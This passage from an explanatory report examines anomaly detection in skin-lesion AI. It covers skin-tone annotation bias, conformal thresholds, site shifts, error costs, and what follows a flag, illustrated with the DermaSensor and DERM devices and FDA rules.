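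The labels may also depend on skin tone. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) examined SkinCon, a set of skin images annotated for visible signs. Among images of the same disease, the odds that annotators had marked redness were only 0.17 times as high on dark skin as on light skin. If they marked redness in half of the light-skin images, they would mark it in about 15% of the dark-skin ones. Some of the difference may be real, since redness is harder to see on dark skin. Whatever the cause, it could affect detectors like those of Burgert and colleagues, whose normal set consisted of images without visible signs such as redness. More images of inflamed dark skin could end up in such a set, and the detector would learn to treat them as normal.

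Editing images can partly test for errors from skin tone. *CAMEO* replaced the skin around a lesion with skin of another tone and checked whether the classifier's output changed. The same swap would show whether a detector's score for a harmless mole depends on the background. But it leaves the mole itself unchanged, and moles can look different on dark skin. Separating the lesion from the surrounding skin by brightness also works less well on skin types V and VI. Training with random backgrounds made the classifier about as robust as training with realistic skin tones, so passing a swap test may reflect robustness to background changes in general more than to skin tone.

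A proper test would need many more patients. To measure a false-alarm rate of 10% to within 3 percentage points, researchers would need about 380 harmless lesions from each skin-type group. Roy and colleagues had 28 familiar cases for types V and VI combined. If a detector wrongly flagged three of them, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 28%.

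## Setting the threshold and acting on a flag

To use anomaly scores in screening, someone has to choose the threshold above which the software flags a lesion and decide what happens after a flag. A lower threshold catches more diseases absent from the training data but also flags more ordinary lesions.

### Thresholds from familiar lesions

A clinic can control its false alarms even without examples of the diseases it hopes to catch. It scores a set of familiar lesions that the detector didn't train on and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of their scores, so about 5% of future familiar lesions should score above it. Training images are unsuitable because a detector usually gives them lower scores than new images.

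A conformal p-value turns "about 5%" into a guarantee. With n held-out familiar lesions, the p-value of a new lesion is

p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as the new score) ÷ (n + 1)

Suppose the clinic has 99 held-out lesions and three of them score at least as high as the new one. The new lesion's p-value is then 4/100, or 0.04, so the clinic would flag it if its threshold were 0.05.

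If the new lesion is familiar and comes from the same source as the 99 held-out lesions, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 5% chance of ranking in the top five, however the scores are distributed. This relies on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the new lesion in with the held-out ones would make no statistical difference.

The two methods differ mainly when there are few held-out lesions. If a clinic had ten and set its threshold at their highest score, a new lesion of a familiar type would have a 1/11 (9%) chance of exceeding it. The smallest possible conformal p-value would also be 1/11, so the conformal rule would flag nothing at the 5% level. At that level, it needs at least 19 held-out lesions to flag anything.

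The guarantee is an average over all the held-out sets a clinic might have drawn. With 100 held-out lesions, the true false-alarm rate at one clinic could plausibly be anywhere from under 2% to about 10%. With 1,000, the range narrows to 3.7–6.4%.

The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over patients, so it could be 4% for nine-tenths of them and 14% for the rest. A clinic can set a separate threshold for each skin-type group, but Roy and colleagues had just 28 lesions for the two darkest skin types, and a threshold set on that few could have an actual false-alarm rate as high as 12%. The 5% rate applies to each lesion, so if a patient has 20 ordinary moles photographed and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

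Neither method guarantees that the detector will catch any unseen disease. A program that assigned scores at random could also keep false alarms at 5%, but it would catch only 5% of unseen disease cases. A clinic could instead choose the threshold that catches 95% of cases of some known rare diseases, but this requires examples of those diseases, and the detector might not catch 95% of cases of a different disease.

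### When a new clinic breaks the guarantee

A new camera or a change in the mix of patients or familiar diseases can break exchangeability. Suppose the scores of familiar lesions follow a bell curve and the threshold flags the top 5%. If a new camera raises every score by half a standard deviation, the detector will flag 12.6% of familiar lesions. If it raises them by a full standard deviation, the detector will flag 26%. A camera that lowers every score by half a standard deviation would cut false alarms to 1.6%, but the detector would probably miss more unseen diseases.

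A fixed threshold can produce different error rates at different sites. Thomas and colleagues report results from two hospital trusts for DERM, the classifier used in NHS hospitals. One version wrongly marked 51% of benign lesions for referral in Birmingham and 59% in West Suffolk. The next version wrongly marked 27% and 30%, a difference small enough to be chance.

Shakir and colleagues found a related problem with conformal prediction sets, which list several possible diagnoses and are meant to include the right one at a chosen rate. The sets became less informative when the team moved its classifier from dermoscopic images to smartphone photographs. For a disease outside the classifier's four diagnoses, no set could contain the right diagnosis.

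The usual remedy is to reset the threshold using familiar lesions from the new clinic. Staff can also track the share of images the detector flags, which requires no diagnoses. If it jumps from 5% to 15% in the week a new camera arrives, the camera is the likely cause. A steady share is weaker evidence that the detector still works well, because it could be catching fewer unseen diseases while flagging just as many images.

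### A clinic with 1,000 lesions

Roy and colleagues' best ensemble had an FPR of 61.4% at 95% TPR. The table applies that figure to 1,000 lesions under both conventions, first with 20 lesions from unseen diseases and then with 200. Twenty is closer to what a clinic that photographs only pigmented moles would see, and 200 is closer to what the teledermatology service that supplied the team's data would see.

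| Unseen diseases | Images counted as positive | Unseen diseases flagged | Familiar lesions flagged | Share of flags that are unseen diseases | Unseen diseases among unflagged lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Unseen | 19 | 602 | 3% | 1 of 379 |
| 20 | Familiar | 8 | 49 | 14% | 12 of 943 |
| 200 | Unseen | 190 | 491 | 28% | 10 of 319 |
| 200 | Familiar | 77 | 40 | 66% | 123 of 883 |

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common unseen diseases are. With the same detector and threshold, one flag in 33 is correct when there are 20 cases of unseen diseases, rising to more than one in four when there are 200.

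Roy and colleagues do not state which class they count as positive, but their wording hints that it is unseen diseases. They describe the AUROC as measuring performance "for outliers", and they use the label "inlier" only for the precision-recall measure.

The uncertainty may matter less than it seems. If the scores of familiar and unseen cases form two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.83 implies an FPR of 61.6% under either convention, which is very close to the published 61.4%. Both rows for each clinic may therefore be roughly right, as two thresholds on the same detector, one that sends most of the clinic's patients for review and one that misses most of the unseen diseases.

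### Putting a price on each error

To choose between such thresholds, a clinic has to decide how bad each kind of error is. Roy and colleagues did this with a cost matrix, which a dermatologist checked:

| True condition | System gives a familiar diagnosis | System withholds its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar disease | 0 if right, 1 if wrong | 0.5 |
| Unseen disease | 1 | 0 |

Withholding the answer on a familiar disease carries half the penalty of a wrong diagnosis, because the user can still seek advice. The best ensemble had a lower penalty than the simpler one at every threshold, where each threshold is defined by the share of unseen diseases it catches. Its penalty was lowest at the threshold that caught 92% of them.

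That 92% is not a target for other clinics, because unseen diseases made up 44% of the test cases, far more than a real service would see. The team also tried only one set of error penalties, in which a missed cancer and a missed ingrown hair both counted as 1.

The effect of other prices is easy to work out. Let u be the probability that a case is an unseen disease, e the classifier's error rate on familiar diseases, c the cost of withholding an answer needlessly and M the cost of missing an unseen disease. Withholding is cheaper when

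u ÷ (1 − u) > (c − e) ÷ M

The ensemble's accuracy on familiar cases was 76.3%, so e is 0.237. With c at 0.5 and M at 1, the system should withhold its answer once the chance of an unseen disease passes 21%. Raising M to 10 lowers this threshold to 2.6%. The rule requires a probability, but many anomaly scores only rank images.

The next table gives the total cost for the 1,000 lesions. The "flag few" threshold flags 5% of familiar lesions, and the "flag many" threshold catches 95% of unseen diseases.

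| Policy | 20 unseen, miss costs 1 | 20 unseen, miss costs 10 | 20 unseen, miss costs 50 | 200 unseen, miss costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer every case | 252 | 432 | 1,232 | 390 |
| Flag few | 257 | 365 | 845 | 323 |
| Flag many | 392 | 401 | 441 | 329 |
| Withhold every answer | 490 | 490 | 490 | 400 |

With the original weights, a clinic with 20 unseen diseases would do slightly better without the detector. The detector is worth using if a miss has a weight of 10, and flagging most of the lesions becomes the best policy if a miss has a weight of 50. With 200 unseen diseases, either threshold is better than no detector even with the original weights. These totals assume that the classifier is wrong equally often on flagged and unflagged familiar lesions. It probably makes more mistakes on the flagged ones, so the table somewhat understates the benefit of flagging.

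### What can follow a flag

The mildest response to a flag is to withhold the classifier's diagnosis and let the clinician proceed as if there were no AI. *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification* (Kurz, Hauser and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on dermoscopic images of eight lesion types in which passing the most uncertain images to an expert raised the accuracy on the rest. This shows that the software can separate easy images from hard ones, but not that patients with the hard ones have better outcomes. Kurz and colleagues call for studies of AI and clinicians working together.

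Withholding the classifier's diagnosis when a lesion is flagged also discards correct answers. Of the 602 familiar lesions flagged at the lower threshold, the classifier would have diagnosed about 459 correctly. Some of the discarded answers could be urgent, and an urgent answer can help even when the diagnosis is wrong. DERM, for example, gave most of its rare cancers wrong labels that still led to a dermatologist referral. A sensible rule is that a flag can raise a case's urgency but never lower it, so a melanoma warning stays in place whatever the anomaly score.

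Referral to a dermatologist is the safest general response to a flag, and the workload it creates depends almost entirely on the threshold. If reviewing one image takes three minutes, the 621 flags at the lower threshold would take 31 hours, and the 57 at the higher one would take under three hours. Some patients will also need an appointment, because photographs may not be enough for a diagnosis.

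Taking a new photograph is easy and makes sense when the first is blurred or has ink or hair across the lesion, but staff may keep taking photographs until one passes. Suppose a clinic uses the higher threshold and refers a patient only if two photographs in a row raise a flag. If the errors were independent, false alarms would fall from 5% to 0.25%, but the clinic would catch only 3 of the 20 unseen diseases instead of 8. Two photographs of the same lesion tend to get similar scores, so the real loss would be smaller. The clinic can avoid most of that loss by retaking only visibly faulty photographs and referring the patient if the fault persists.

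A flag should not automatically lead to a biopsy. In Roy and colleagues' test data, only 64 of the 937 rare-disease cases were high risk. At that rate, 621 biopsies would find 19 cases of diseases the AI was never trained on, one or two of them high risk. A flag should prompt a doctor to examine the lesion and decide whether to biopsy it based on what they see and the patient's history.

### When nothing is flagged

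At the higher threshold, the absence of a flag gives very little reassurance, though a patient or a busy doctor may read it as good news. Unseen diseases make up 2% of all 1,000 lesions and 1.3% of the unflagged ones. At the lower threshold, only 0.3% of the unflagged lesions are unseen diseases, which is more reassuring, but only 379 lesions go unflagged.

Users may also take "no anomaly found" next to a lesion to mean that the lesion is benign. It could still be a melanoma, because the detector may have been trained on melanoma and so not flag it as an anomaly. It would be safer to display nothing when the detector finds no anomaly.

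The best data on false reassurance come from DermaSensor, a handheld device authorised in the United States in January 2024. It shines white light into the skin instead of taking a photograph. An algorithm then checks whether the scattered light resembles that from melanoma, basal cell carcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma, rather than whether it is anomalous. The device displays either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further", and "Investigate Further" comes with a score from 1 to 10.

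Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc. · QZS · Jan 12, 2024 · General, Plastic Surgery* (2024) reproduces the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decision summary for the DermaSensor device. In the main trial, 30 primary care physicians scanned 1,579 suspicious lesions and then had all of them biopsied. The device caught 95.5% of the cancers and severely atypical nevi, compared with 83.0% for the physicians. It correctly cleared 20.7% of the low-risk lesions, compared with 54.2% for the physicians. Of the 291 lesions it marked "Monitor", ten (3.4%) were cancers or severely atypical nevi.

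A "Monitor" result was also hard to reproduce. In a separate test on 64 lesions, repeat scans matched a negative result only 46% of the time, compared with 95% for a positive one.

In another study, 77 physicians judged images of mostly pigmented lesions before and after seeing the device's result. They correctly changed 248 decisions from no referral to referral and dropped 49 referrals that patients needed, so the device helped about five times as often as it harmed. But the 49 dropped referrals show that it can falsely reassure physicians even about cancers it was built to find.

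### Lesions outside an authorised product's scope

DermaSensor has no output that marks a lesion as unfamiliar. Its makers never tested it on rare skin cancers, so under the FDA's conditions physicians should not use it on lesions that suggest one, according to the summary that Innolitics reproduces. The training and tuning data contained only seven malignant lesions other than the common skin cancers. The conditions also exclude lesions on the palms, soles and genitals, under the nails, and on scars or tattoos. The company also says on its website that the device is not a screening tool.

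These limits work only if a physician who is not a dermatologist suspects a rare cancer before using the device. A Merkel cell carcinoma that looks like a basal cell carcinoma would not raise that suspicion, and the device would then give a result as if the lesion were one of the types it was trained on.

A newer FDA order, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices* (2026), takes the same approach to devices for dermatologists. The order, in force since April 2026, moved two older types of skin-cancer device into a less strict class. FDA recognises that someone might use a device on a lesion it was not designed for. As safeguards, it requires labelling, precision tests and tests of whether users can operate the device correctly. The rules do not require software to detect an unfamiliar lesion by itself.

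The order also complicates the advice to reset a threshold at each new clinic. According to FDA, a changed cut-off would probably need a new clearance unless the manufacturer had the change approved in advance in a written plan. A company that wants to adjust an anomaly threshold for each clinic would have to describe the procedure in that plan. The agency had not authorised any skin-lesion app for the general public when it published the order.

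In Britain, DERM relies on hospital staff to exclude lesions outside its intended use. The software then compares each remaining lesion with thresholds chosen to meet sensitivity targets. Thomas and colleagues report targets of at least 95% for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma, and 90% for basal cell carcinoma and two precancerous or very early conditions, but there is no target for rare cancers.

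The figures from that study also show what it costs to have a dermatologist review every discharge:

| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Patients DERM marked for discharge | 1,561 | 1,783 |
| Sent on to the hospital by the reviewer | 583 | 734 |
| Skin cancers found among them | 12 | 0 |

The reviewers overruled DERM in about four cases out of ten. With the older version, they found one cancer for every 49 patients they sent on. With the newer version they found none, which could support dropping the review, but that version had assessed only three rare cancers, too few to show that it can handle them without review. It also missed more of the precancerous and atypical lesions. In Birmingham, it picked up 87.4% of all lesions needing referral, down from 93.4% with the older version, although its sensitivity for cancer rose.

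If a hospital drops the second review, as NICE allows during its three-year trial period, the exclusion rules and cautious thresholds become the main protection against missing an unfamiliar cancer. An anomaly detector could add another check by holding back the discharge of any patient whose image looks unusual.

### Prospective trials

DermaSensor and DERM, which both look for named cancers, were tested in prospective trials, meaning researchers enrolled patients and recorded the software's results before they knew the diagnoses. Shakir and colleagues mention another prospective trial, PROVE-AI, which tested an open-source system on dermoscopic images. By contrast, Roy and colleagues, Lu and Xu, and Mohseni and colleagues tested their detectors on stored photographs, so their results could not affect anyone's care.

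A hospital could start with a silent trial, in which the detector scores every new image but nobody sees the result until the patient has a diagnosis. This carries little risk and would show the real false-alarm rate. Measuring how many rare cancers the detector catches would take far longer. Of the 8,571 lesions DERM assessed, 19 were rare cancers, and at that rate a trial would need about 45,000 lesions to include 100.
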